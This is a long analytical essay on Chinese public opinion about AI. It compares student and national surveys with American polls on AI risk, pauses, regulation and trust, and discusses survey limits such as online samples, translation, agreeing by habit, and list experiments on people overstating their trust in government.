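Corvino and Li recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞), two online platforms that are each open only to current students of one of the universities. They paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. They also asked students to name their university and checked their IP addresses. These measures kept out bots, outsiders and people answering twice, but participation was voluntary, so students interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. About 60 per cent of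 respondents were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, but Corvino and Li estimated from indirect sources that the share of men among all students was similar, so they did not weight the results.

The table gives the main answers in percentages. Rows may not add up to exactly 100.

| Statement or question | Yes or agree | Neutral or uncertain | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
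| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.5 | 32.6 |
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI | 35.2 | 21 | 43.3 |
| Worried about AI's effects on their own lives | 31.2 | 20.1 | 49.1 |
| AI will be developed safely without China-US cooperation | 25.7 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 19.0 | 63.7 |

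Anyone quoting the survey should use the figures in the body of the article, because the opening summary drops digits. The summary puts support for regulation at 31 per cent instead of 85.3, and the share of students who doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation at 7 per cent instead of 60.7.

The 17.3 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the article words the question as "How worried are you" that AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race, but reports the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could pose an extinction-level threat. A student who thought extinction possible but very unlikely might say she wasn't worried, and the article would then count her as disagreeing. The 63.7 per cent who disagreed may therefore include some people who accept that the danger exists.

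Half the students expected AI to surpass human intelligence and nearly 64 per cent rejected the idea that it threatens humanity, so at least 14 per cent must have expected AI to surpass people without seeing it as a threat to humanity. They may have thought that people would stay in charge, or that a more intelligent machine would have no reason to harm anyone. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to expect it to surpass human intelligence.

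About 83 per cent of men and 76 per cent of women thought AI would do more good than harm. Men are also more optimistic than women in American surveys.

### How different were Americans?

Corvino and Li took several questions from 2023 American polls, but only some of the results are closely comparable. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. This is hard to compare with the 17 per cent in China, because YouGov asked how likely extinction was, whereas the Chinese question mentions worry. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, got lower American estimates when it asked about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years.

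The closest comparison comes from a question about the most likely causes of human extinction, which Corvino and Li took almost unchanged from Rethink Priorities. Chinese students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in 2023. The two groups answered this question similarly, though they appeared to differ in how much they feared extinction.

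The students seem to have been more worried than Americans about AI in everyday life. Rethink Priorities found that 72 per cent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their lives. When Corvino and Li used the same wording, only 49 per cent of the students gave a similar answer. Part of the difference may come from the fifth of students who were neutral or uncertain, and AI had also advanced in the year between the surveys. Still, the result contradicts the simple view that Americans worry more about AI than Chinese people do.

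Another problem is that students at top universities may be less concerned about extinction from AI than other people in the same country. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two American polls that used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The polls were too far apart in time for an exact comparison, but if elite students in China are also less concerned than the general public, comparing the Chinese students with American adults exaggerates the difference between the countries.

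The 2026 survey avoids this problem because it used similar samples in every country. It found a real gap between China and the United States on existential threats, but the gap was less than one point on a seven-point scale.

### Last among causes of extinction, second among AI risks

The students Corvino and Li surveyed ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how concerning they were, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, behind surveillance or loss of privacy, which received 26.6 per cent. Misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems followed.

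These results are compatible because the students were comparing AI with different things. They ranked AI against other causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, by likelihood, and ranked extinction against other risks of AI, such as surveillance and false news, by how much each concerned them. A student could therefore think AI the least likely of the five causes and still worry about extinction more than any other AI risk.

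The wording also differed. "Misaligned AI" suggests an AI with the wrong goals, while "existential risk" could include people using AI to build a weapon or start a nuclear war. A student who feared only misuse could therefore rank misaligned AI last and existential risk first.

A fairly small minority of first-choice votes may also have been enough to put existential risk second. If the students chose from the seven kinds of risk that the article lists, existential risk must have received between about 12 and 27 per cent of first choices, because the top option received 26.6 per cent. The share who agreed that AI could threaten the human race, 17.3 per cent, is within that range.

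Existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li combined the students' full rankings. This could have happened if a minority ranked existential risk first and many others ranked it near the bottom, while most ranked misinformation near the top. The article doesn't give the complete rankings, so this explanation is a guess.

### How 63 and 17 per cent can both be true

The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed news outlet, ran its poll in early March 2024. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and 63 per cent agreed that AI's continued development might lead to a loss of control. The pollsters did not make clear what they meant by loss of control or ask people to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits.

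Timing and age explain little of the gap between this poll and the student survey, since the two took place about six weeks apart and both reached mostly young people. But their questions were about different things. The Chinese term 失控 ("loss of control") is loose enough to cover a trading program that crashes a stock market or a chatbot that ignores its maker's rules, neither of which would threaten the human race. The Paper also asked whether AI "might" lead to a loss of control, while the students, going by the article's wording, were asked how worried they were.

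The two poll results are compatible. In a group of 100 people, 63 could think that AI might get out of control, with 46 of them expecting engineers or the government to contain the damage and the other 17 fearing for humanity. The two polls had different respondents, so they can't show that Chinese opinion divides this way, but the figures alone aren't evidence of confusion or dishonesty.

More people in China seem to accept the danger when a question assumes very powerful or uncontrolled AI than when it asks about their own fears. In CLAI's 2021 survey, 68 per cent said that strong AI would pose an existential risk, but only half of the students surveyed in 2024 expected AI ever to become more intelligent than humans. The 2026 survey also asked people to imagine uncontrolled development.

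Concordia AI reached a compatible conclusion in May 2024. It thought the Chinese public seemed to believe that frontier AI could cause human extinction but that people could control the risk. It urged caution because no Chinese poll had a fully representative sample and the polls on frontier AI were "not at all representative". The 2026 Ipsos sample is clearly better because it has quotas for age, sex and region, but it still leaves out people who don't use the internet.

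### Should developers pause?

CLAI, whose founder Zeng Yi had signed the 2023 pause letter, also asked people in China about the letter's proposal. Corvino and Li report that 27.4 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 5.65 per cent supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. If these were alternative answers to one question, about 33 per cent wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35 per cent of students who wanted one in April 2024.

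By contrast, 90.8 per cent of CLAI's respondents supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Such a framework is much easier to support than a pause, which would delay products that people want. It sounds responsible and has no obvious downside, and the question didn't specify what it would require. The results therefore show that most respondents liked the idea of safety rules, but don't show how much progress they would give up for them.

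Americans surveyed in 2023 were more supportive of a pause than the Chinese students, among whom opponents outnumbered supporters by eight points. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against, depending on the wording, while Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

Part of this gap may come from what respondents read before answering. YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had. The Chinese question, as printed by Corvino and Li, mentions no signatories. People are more likely to support an unfamiliar proposal if experts endorse it. The Rethink Priorities poll found less support than YouGov's, though other differences between the pollsters could also explain this. The letter was also recent news when the Americans answered, but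 a year old when the students did.

No newer poll seems to have asked people in both countries the same question about a pause. The closest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), who studied in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* whether people would choose safety or innovation as the aim of AI rules. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 people online for the study in December 2025, across seven countries and including 2,036 people in China.

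Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This randomization let Lundgren and Tallberg measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Respondents also had to choose between things they want, which a simple question about safety rules doesn't require.

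Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in China and India. In China it was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.072), although it was when Lundgren and Tallberg analysed the answers without weighting them. Chinese respondents probably lean slightly towards safety, but much less than Americans do.

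Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth. They also found that, across all seven countries, people with high levels of education, high incomes and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety. This is another reason to suspect that Tsinghua and Peking University students are less cautious than the wider Chinese public.

### Who should make the rules?

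The students' strongest agreement was on regulation by the Chinese government, at 85.3 per cent. Some may have been uncomfortable disagreeing because the question was about their own government. But support was sometimes similarly high in American polls, though it was lower for more specific proposals. Among the polls that Corvino and Li cite, 82 per cent of Americans supported regulation in November 2022, 70 per cent supported federal regulation in a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, and 55 per cent in a January 2023 Monmouth University poll supported a federal agency like the one that approves medicines.

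In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in all seven countries to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether AI "requires regulation". China had the highest average at 5.59, followed by Britain (5.54), the United States (5.40), Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28), South Africa (5.07) and India (4.77). China's lead over Britain was too small to be meaningful. Strong support for regulation is therefore not unusual, but China, unlike Britain and the United States, combines it with great optimism about AI. India is also optimistic about AI, but its support for regulation is weaker.

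Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States all trusted governments more than technology firms to write the rules for AI, and this preference was strongest in China. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred firms.

Among the students, 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and only a quarter were confident that it would. Their views on cooperation itself are harder to summarise, because some of those who disagreed may have thought it would make AI safe, while others may have doubted that anything would.

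But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, the wider Chinese public was the only one to prefer national regulation to international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey a few weeks later, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any of the other eight countries that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace, so a low opinion of international rules in general doesn't explain their preference for national regulation.

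These answers can fit together, because someone may want China and the United States to warn each other about dangerous models but not want foreigners to decide what Chinese companies can build. American opinion also depends on the kind of cooperation. In two polls from late 2023 by the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation, 59 per cent supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but 71 per cent disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling its high-performance chips to China.

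## How far can opinion surveys in China be trusted and compared?

Almost all the Chinese figures on AI come from online surveys of volunteers, in a country where some opinions can get people into trouble. Published percentages can therefore differ from what people think. Some errors make the Chinese public look more hopeful about AI than it is, and others make it look more frightened.

### Who is missing from the online panels

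Ipsos warns in its method notes that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and asks readers to treat the results as the views of more "connected" people. Academic surveys have the same problem. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users about trust in government and used quotas to make the sample resemble the country's internet population. The respondents were still younger and better educated, which Nicholson and Huang describe as typical of online surveys in China. They then weighted the answers to match the internet users in a nationally representative survey, but this still leaves out everyone who is offline.

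*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in early 2025. People who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, while people with less education tended to be more concerned than excited. If people in China follow the same pattern, an online panel there is likely to overstate excitement.

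Worry about jobs may follow the opposite pattern. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Much of the difference arises because poorer and less educated people more often say they are unsure. Online panels include too few people with no opinion, so they can exaggerate both enthusiasm for AI and fear for jobs. In Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 34 per cent of adults across 18 middle-income countries were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and a median of 28 per cent had heard nothing at all about AI.

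Surveys in India show how much an online sample can differ from the whole population. In Ipsos's online survey of late 2021, 71 per cent of Indian respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Poushter and colleagues report that when Pew interviewed Indians face to face more than three years later, only 46 per cent had heard or read even a little about AI. The Ipsos figure therefore can't represent the views of the country as a whole.

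The error is probably smaller in China, where far more people are online. If a fifth of the Chinese population does not use the internet, roughly in line with official figures, and these people trust AI only as much as Americans do (32 per cent), Edelman's figure of 87 per cent would fall to 76 per cent (0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 32). This assumes that the panel represents Chinese internet users well. If it contains too many AI enthusiasts, the true figure is even lower.

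Respondents' ages can also affect results. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) found adults under 35 more likely than those aged 50 and over to be mainly excited, and less likely to be mainly concerned. Samples made up mostly of young people, such as The Paper's poll on loss of control, may therefore lean towards optimism. But this pattern can change quickly, as in Sweden, where the share of under-35s who were mainly concerned rose from 24 to 45 per cent in a year and overtook the share among older people. In Edelman's Chinese sample, trust barely differed by age, so an excess of young respondents can't explain much of the 87 per cent.

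### Why Pew has no Chinese figures

The surveys that deal best with these problems do not cover China. In 2025, Pew surveyed 25 other countries. It interviewed people by phone in 13 and face to face in ten, and used panels recruited by random sampling in Australia and the United States. Pew also asked whether people trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and in the median country 27 per cent said they did.

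Pew's 2026 survey covered 36 countries as well as the West Bank and East Jerusalem. It included Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, but again not China. Its finding that concern about AI outweighs excitement in most of the world therefore neither confirms nor contradicts reports of Chinese optimism.

Chinese law is a likely reason for the gap. Rules issued by the National Bureau of Statistics in 2004 bar foreign organisations from running surveys in China themselves. They have to commission a licensed Chinese firm, and surveys on social questions also need official approval, though ordinary market research does not. This may help explain why many of the Chinese figures come from commercial pollsters who ask about products, trust and work, and why few concern catastrophe.

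The rules make good surveys difficult but not impossible. Nicholson and Huang cite several nationally representative ones, including the 2018 World Values Survey and the China Family Panel Studies. Adding a few questions about AI to such a survey would reveal more about Chinese opinion than another online poll with ten times as many respondents.

Until someone asks Pew's question in China, other Asian countries give a rough idea of how the results might change. In Ipsos's online surveys, people in Indonesia are about as excited about AI as people in China. When Pew interviewed Indonesians in person in 2025, 14 per cent were more excited than concerned, 32 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 49 per cent felt both equally. The results differ partly because of the samples and partly because Pew's question makes people weigh one feeling against the other. A Pew survey in China could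 well find similarly modest excitement, even if nobody there had changed their mind.

### The question and its translation

Gallup and Pew published results for 37 countries within a week of each other in September 2026, and their findings appeared to disagree. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own article, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries. In Pew's survey, people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and far more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

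Gallup and Pew ask different questions, and their lists of countries may also differ. Someone who finds AI useful but expects her brother to lose his job because of it could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a negative one.

Translation can cause the same problem within a single survey. Corvino and Li wanted to ask students about "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. They couldn't translate the term literally, so they used the more common Chinese phrase 前沿人工智能 ("frontier AI"). They tried to frame each question so that people would answer the same way in either language. But a student in Beijing who reads "frontier AI" may picture the best chatbot she has used, which is much less alarming than a technology that transforms society. This would lower the measured fear of AI.

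The terms 失控 ("loss of control") and *anquan* ("safety" or "security") are so broad that they raise measured concern about frontier AI risk by including people who are worried about ordinary malfunctions or stolen data. *The State of AI Safety in China* writes "AI safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either. This works in translation, but pollsters need a more specific wording and would do better to describe the harm, for example by asking about AI systems that people cannot switch off.

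### Agreeing by habit

People in some countries may be more likely than people in others to agree with almost any statement. Suppose that out of 100 respondents, ten agree with everything, 54 think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and 36 think the opposite. If the pollster asks whether they agree that the benefits are greater, 64 will say yes. If the pollster asks whether they agree that the drawbacks are greater, 46 will say yes. The two results add up to 110 because ten people agree with both statements. A pollster can measure this habit by giving each version to a random half of the sample, but Ipsos's question on benefits uses only the version that says they are greater.

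Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, which raises ratings of both AI's benefits and its risks. One way to reduce this bias is to subtract the ratings of two opposite statements within each country, which largely cancels it out. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Chinese respondents rated the statement that AI would help with existential threats 0.25 points higher than the statement that unchecked AI could pose them (5.14 − 4.89). Americans rated the first statement 1.15 points lower than the second (4.44 − 5.59). The difference between the countries is therefore probably real.

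People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Psychologists have often found that East Asian respondents choose the middle of a scale more often, and the ends less often, than North Americans do. Edelman counts only ratings above the midpoint as trust, so a preference for the middle would make China look less trusting than it is. It would also pull China's average on existential threats towards the midpoint, which might explain part of the gap between China's 4.89 and the American 5.59.

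### Preference falsification and the list experiment

Preference falsification means that people state an opinion they don't hold because their real opinion seems risky or unwelcome. A larger or better-chosen sample doesn't fix this, since everyone in it may have the same reason to be careful. Political scientists try to measure such falsification with a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without stating it directly.

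Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people trust a powerful official. All the numbers here are invented.

1. She divides 1,000 people into two groups at random.
2. She shows the first group a list of four kinds of people and asks how many of them they trust, but not which ones. The average answer is 2.1.
3. She shows the second group the same list with the official added. The average answer is 2.8.
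4. Since chance made the two groups alike, the official must account for the difference of 0.7. About 70 in 100 people trust him.
5. She also asks everyone directly, and 90 in 100 say they trust him. About 20 in 100 have therefore overstated their trust.

Someone in the second group who answers three doesn't reveal whether they trust the official, because the three could be any items on the list. Someone who trusts everyone on the list does reveal it, because an answer of five must include the official. Nicholson and Huang's list of neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police avoids this, because few people trust drug users.

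They ran their experiment between April and June 2018, just after China removed its presidential term limits. The table shows their results in percentages, alongside those of the earlier survey they use for comparison, a face-to-face national survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang.

| Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government (Tang, 2012–13) | 92 | 88 | 4 |
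| Trusts the central government (2018) | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| Trusts the local government (2018) | 72.3 | 67 | 5.3 |
| Supports removing the presidential term limit (2018) | 59.6 | 37 | 22.6 |

The term-limit figures exclude people who answered the direct question neutrally. Most of them appeared to be opponents who did not say so, since the list experiment estimated their support at 44.2 per cent.

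Nicholson and Huang conclude that people in China exaggerate their trust in the central government, but that most do trust it. They cite two other online experiments that found gaps of 25 and 28 points for national leaders or the central government. Estimates of how much people overstate their support therefore range from 4 to 28 points, and researchers disagree about why.

Part of the reason may be how people were surveyed. Tang's respondents were interviewed in person, and any who counted on their fingers in front of the interviewer may not have felt anonymous. They might then have hidden their views in the list experiment too, which would make the gap look too small. Online respondents have no interviewer, but may suspect that someone is monitoring their connection. In either case, the list experiment would still overstate support for the government. Nicholson and Huang also think the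 subject may have become more sensitive between 2012 and 2018.

Careless answers can have the opposite effect. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference of 0.5 looks like 50 per cent support whatever the question. If 90 per cent of people really trust the government but a fifth of respondents pick their number at random, the list experiment will show 82 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50). A researcher would report eight points of falsification even though nobody had lied. Carelessness pulls results towards 50 per cent, so it is a poor explanation for the term-limit result, which fell from well above 50 to well below it.

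List experiments are also imprecise, because the researcher has to infer one opinion from a total that includes several others. Nicholson and Huang's estimate of trust in local government is 67 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval extends below 50, a margin of error of at least 17 points, so the 5.3-point gap for local government could easily be due to chance.

Nicholson and Huang measured "self-monitoring", the degree to which people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People who did this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that fear is not the only motive. People with high incomes also overstated their trust, while those with low incomes did not. This is a problem for online polls in China, because their panels over-represent well-off people, who may also be the least candid.

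### Is AI a sensitive subject?

Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on attitudes to AI in China, so the size of any falsification is a guess. The 2018 results suggest that it depends on how closely a question touches the leadership. The gap was largest for a decision that let Xi Jinping stay in office, and smallest for local government, which people in China criticise more freely. A question about whether a chatbot is trustworthy has even less to do with loyalty to the leadership, so most questions about AI probably produce a smaller gap than questions about the central government.

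Corvino and Li's survey gives some evidence that students answered candidly. The students' top worry about AI was surveillance or loss of privacy, and a student anxious to please the authorities could have chosen a safer answer, such as misinformation. But the students may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than by the state.

Some AI questions are more political. Corvino and Li note that the answers to two such questions in their survey, on regulation by the Chinese government and on cooperation with the United States, matched the government's preferences. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, and some might have worried about who would see them. The results on who should write the rules for AI deserve the same caution, because preferring companies to the government is a rejection of the state in China in a way that it isn't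 in Brazil.

AI is also a national project in China, and people may feel that doubting it sounds unpatriotic or old-fashioned. This would inflate reported trust and excitement even if no one were afraid to answer honestly. The effect of such pressure on answers about catastrophe is harder to predict. Official documents have discussed loss of control since September 2024, so respondents who worry about it can say so without disagreeing with the government.

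A researcher could test this cheaply by using "artificial intelligence" instead of the central government in Nicholson and Huang's list, and by running the same experiment in the United States. Americans may have their own reasons for hiding enthusiasm for AI, such as having friends who dislike it.

### Which comparisons survive?

The usual margin of error covers only one of these problems. Of the 1,028 students surveyed, 17.3 per cent agreed that AI could threaten the human race, which gives a margin of about 2.3 points either way (1.96 × √(0.173 × 0.827 / 1,028) ≈ 0.023). The true figure would then be between 15 and 19.6 per cent, but only for students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and only if Corvino and Li had drawn them at random instead of recruiting volunteers on a campus forum.

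The margin of error doesn't measure how these students differ from other people in China, such as farmers in Gansu or factory workers in Dongguan. Surveying 10,000 students would shrink it to about 0.7 points, but the sample would be just as unlike the rest of the country. Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to China as a whole.

A large gap is much harder to attribute to false answers. Suppose that 25 in every 100 of Edelman's Chinese respondents said they trusted AI when they did not, and that all the Americans answered honestly. Trust in China would then fall from 87 to 62 per cent, still 30 points above the American 32. The figure of 25 is only illustrative. It comes from the high end of the list experiments, which asked about something far more sensitive than AI.

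If we also apply the earlier assumption about people who are offline, Chinese trust falls to 56 per cent (0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 32), still 24 points above the American figure. In the Chinese survey, 87 of every 100 people said they trusted AI. Falsification alone would close the gap only if 55 of those 87, nearly two-thirds, were pretending.

Smaller gaps mostly disappear after the same adjustment. In Edelman's poll, China led the United States by 26 points on whether generative AI would help solve climate and energy problems, and subtracting 25 points leaves a lead of one. China's 31-point lead on working lives would fall to six, which is close to the margin of error for two samples of 1,000. These leads may well be real, since falsification on such questions is probably much lower than 25 points, but unlike the gap in trust, they depend on that assumption.

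Repeating a question makes measurements of change more reliable, because an error that stays the same cancels out. If Ipsos's Chinese panel was ten points too hopeful in both 2021 and 2025, the nine-point rise between them is still correct. This requires the panel's membership and people's willingness to speak freely to stay roughly constant, and Edelman's uneven results on trust in China suggest that they don't always. The repeated surveys are therefore good evidence that China has remained far more positive about AI than the United States, but weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing.

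The polls on extinction and loss of control have neither advantage. Nobody has repeated the student survey or The Paper's poll in a comparable form. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, the best international one, China's average on existential threats was only 0.7 points below the American one. If a third of Chinese respondents had chosen an answer two points below their real opinion, that would explain almost the whole difference. Taiwan's higher average of 5.33 would fit this explanation, because people there answered in Chinese without the same political pressure, but it would fit equally well if people in Taiwan were more worried.

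## How do economic experience, daily use and trust in government shape Chinese opinion?

Insincere answers may explain part of the gap in trust between China and the United States, but people in China probably have other reasons for being hopeful about AI too. Xinhua suggests practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Foreign reporters often add trust in the government and a culture at ease with machines. Most of these explanations come from interviews, and any of them sounds convincing to someone who already knows that Chinese people are optimistic. Comparing what each one implies about other countries, earlier years or different groups within China makes them easier to tell apart.

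### Growth and national pride

According to the growth explanation, people judge a new technology by what earlier ones did for them. Grace Shao, founder of the newsletter AI Proem, told CNN in September 2026 that technology had brought ordinary people money and convenience, and that they assumed AI could do the same. Her remark appears in Actualno's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's report.

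Qian describes large, fast changes in China in her essay on Chinese optimism, which first appeared in the magazine Asterisk. The number of private cars rose from one million in 1992 to almost ten million in 2002. The country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. Some people who had never had a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone.

If such experiences make people hopeful, people in other countries that grew quickly should be hopeful too. Gallup's 2026 poll, conducted with Microsoft, gives this some support. It asked adults who had heard of AI whether it would help people in their country and improve their own daily lives. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 93 per cent in China and 91 per cent in Vietnam answered both questions positively. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*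 reports that only 36 per cent of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, but ABC Color gives 36 per cent as the share who answered negatively. Both articles place the United States among the most pessimistic countries in the poll.

Vietnam, like China, grew quickly after introducing market reforms. But it also has a Communist government that controls the media and a long history of Chinese cultural influence, so its resemblance to China is consistent with almost every proposed explanation.

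Other countries fit the growth explanation less well. ABC Color lists Afghanistan, the Palestinian territories, Malawi, Bangladesh and Egypt among the least optimistic places, so being poor and hoping to catch up is not enough to make people optimistic. Bangladesh fits especially poorly because its economy grew quickly for most of the past two decades. Israel is already rich, yet 69 per cent of people there gave hopeful answers.

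Edelman found almost no difference in trust by age within China, although the growth explanation implies that older people, who saw the greatest change, should be more hopeful than young people starting work in a slower economy. Parents may have passed their confidence on to their children, but that would be hard to test. Edelman's figure for trust in AI was also higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though PBS reports that economic growth had been slowing.

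Comparing regions would be more informative. Qian reports that the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, while workers in the industrial northeast were losing their jobs. If growth is the main cause of optimism, people in the delta should now be much more hopeful about AI than people in the northeast.

National pride may matter even to people whose incomes have barely risen. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China had always seen technology as a source of national pride. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* traces this attitude to memories of poverty and national humiliation. Qian adds that every Chinese pupil learns how the Qing empire missed the industrial revolution and then lost to foreign powers.

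The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) describes one case in which pride seemed to outweigh fear. When someone used the Chinese video model Seedance to make a clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, Hollywood writers said their jobs would soon be obsolete. Many people in China reacted with pride, and the film director Jia Zhangke used the model to make a short film in which he talks to an AI version of himself. But Jia is already famous, so he has less to fear from the model than a junior editor.

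### Does using AI make people optimistic?

In a September 2026 Morgan Stanley survey, 80 per cent of Chinese respondents and 54 per cent of Americans used AI at least once a week. Poe Zhao, founder of the newsletter Hello China Tech, told CNN that most people in China first encounter AI as a cheap product and only later as a subject of debate, so they judge it by what it does for them.

Price is also a factor. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *New York Times* report that most leading Chinese models are free and that companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. The same report cites a KPMG finding that 69 per cent of people in China see more benefits than risks in AI, so KPMG is probably the unnamed source of Xinhua's identical figure.

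The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for China as a whole. Fortune (2026) cites a government-controlled internet centre's estimate that more than 600 million people were using generative AI in December 2025. That is about 43 per cent of the population. The number had risen by 142 per cent in a year, so it was probably much higher by September. Morgan Stanley may also have counted other kinds of AI. However, Báo Mới's *Phương Tây lo AI hủy diệt thế giới* reports that the chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026 and DeepSeek had about 123 million. Even if nobody used both, that would be only 39 per cent of the population, although users of rival apps would add to the total.

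*Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which just over 54 per cent used AI, so Morgan Stanley's respondents were probably keener internet users than average. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes chatbot use in China as broad but shallow.

Using AI may make people optimistic because they find it helpful. Optimistic people may also be more willing to try it, and anxious people may avoid it. Or another factor, such as an office job, may lead people both to use AI and to like it.

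Free chatbots did not create the gap between Chinese and American opinion of AI, though they may have helped to preserve Chinese optimism. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Ipsos found a 43-point gap between the two countries on whether AI does more good than harm. Hundreds of millions of people in China then started using chatbots, but by 2025 the gap had hardly changed. Older uses of AI, such as video recommendations and payment by face scan, could have contributed to the gap before chatbots arrived.

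Comparisons between countries also suggest that use has a limited effect on opinion. Cave reports that 12 per cent of people in Vietnam use AI every day, compared with 23 per cent in the United States. Diego-Rosell told Cave that Western countries tended to combine high use with high concern. In five of them, including Britain and the United States, no more than half of daily users trust the information AI gives them, according to ABC Color.

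Within almost every country Gallup polled, however, the heaviest users were the least anxious. In the United States, 68 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80 per cent of less frequent users and 74 per cent of people who had never used it. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much use could matter:

1. About 23 per cent of Americans use AI daily and 32 per cent have never used it, which leaves about 45 per cent in between.
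2. The share of all Americans who worry is then about 75 per cent (0.23 × 68 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.32 × 74).
3. If use alone caused the differences between the groups, and every American became a daily user, the share would fall to 68 per cent.

That would be a fall of about seven points, whereas polls of the two countries differ by 40 points or more on benefits, excitement and trust. Even seven points is probably too high, because some daily users must have been less anxious to begin with. The estimate leaves out any effect of living in a society where everyone else uses AI, and it measures worry, which is not exactly the opposite of optimism. But daily use would have to affect opinion very differently in China to explain most of the gap.

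Daily use may have more influence on what people think of when they hear "AI". A mother who uses her phone to correct her son's homework will probably think of that before she thinks of a machine that resists being switched off. She may never have considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which is different from judging it unlikely.

### Trust that the state will step in

People who expect the government to stop dangerous AI can accept that the technology is dangerous and still feel calm. In an Edelman survey cited by CNN, 86 per cent of people in China trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Xu Jingyuan, a 22-year-old business student from Beijing, told CNN that the government was "absolutely capable" of managing AI's risks. Su thought that Americans expected big companies to escape scrutiny unless whistle-blowers spoke up, whereas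 people in China were very confident that the government would intervene.

People in China probably overstate their trust in the government. List experiments estimate that they do so by between 4 and 28 percentage points. Subtracting the highest estimate from Edelman's figure for China leaves 58 per cent, which is still 19 points above the American figure.

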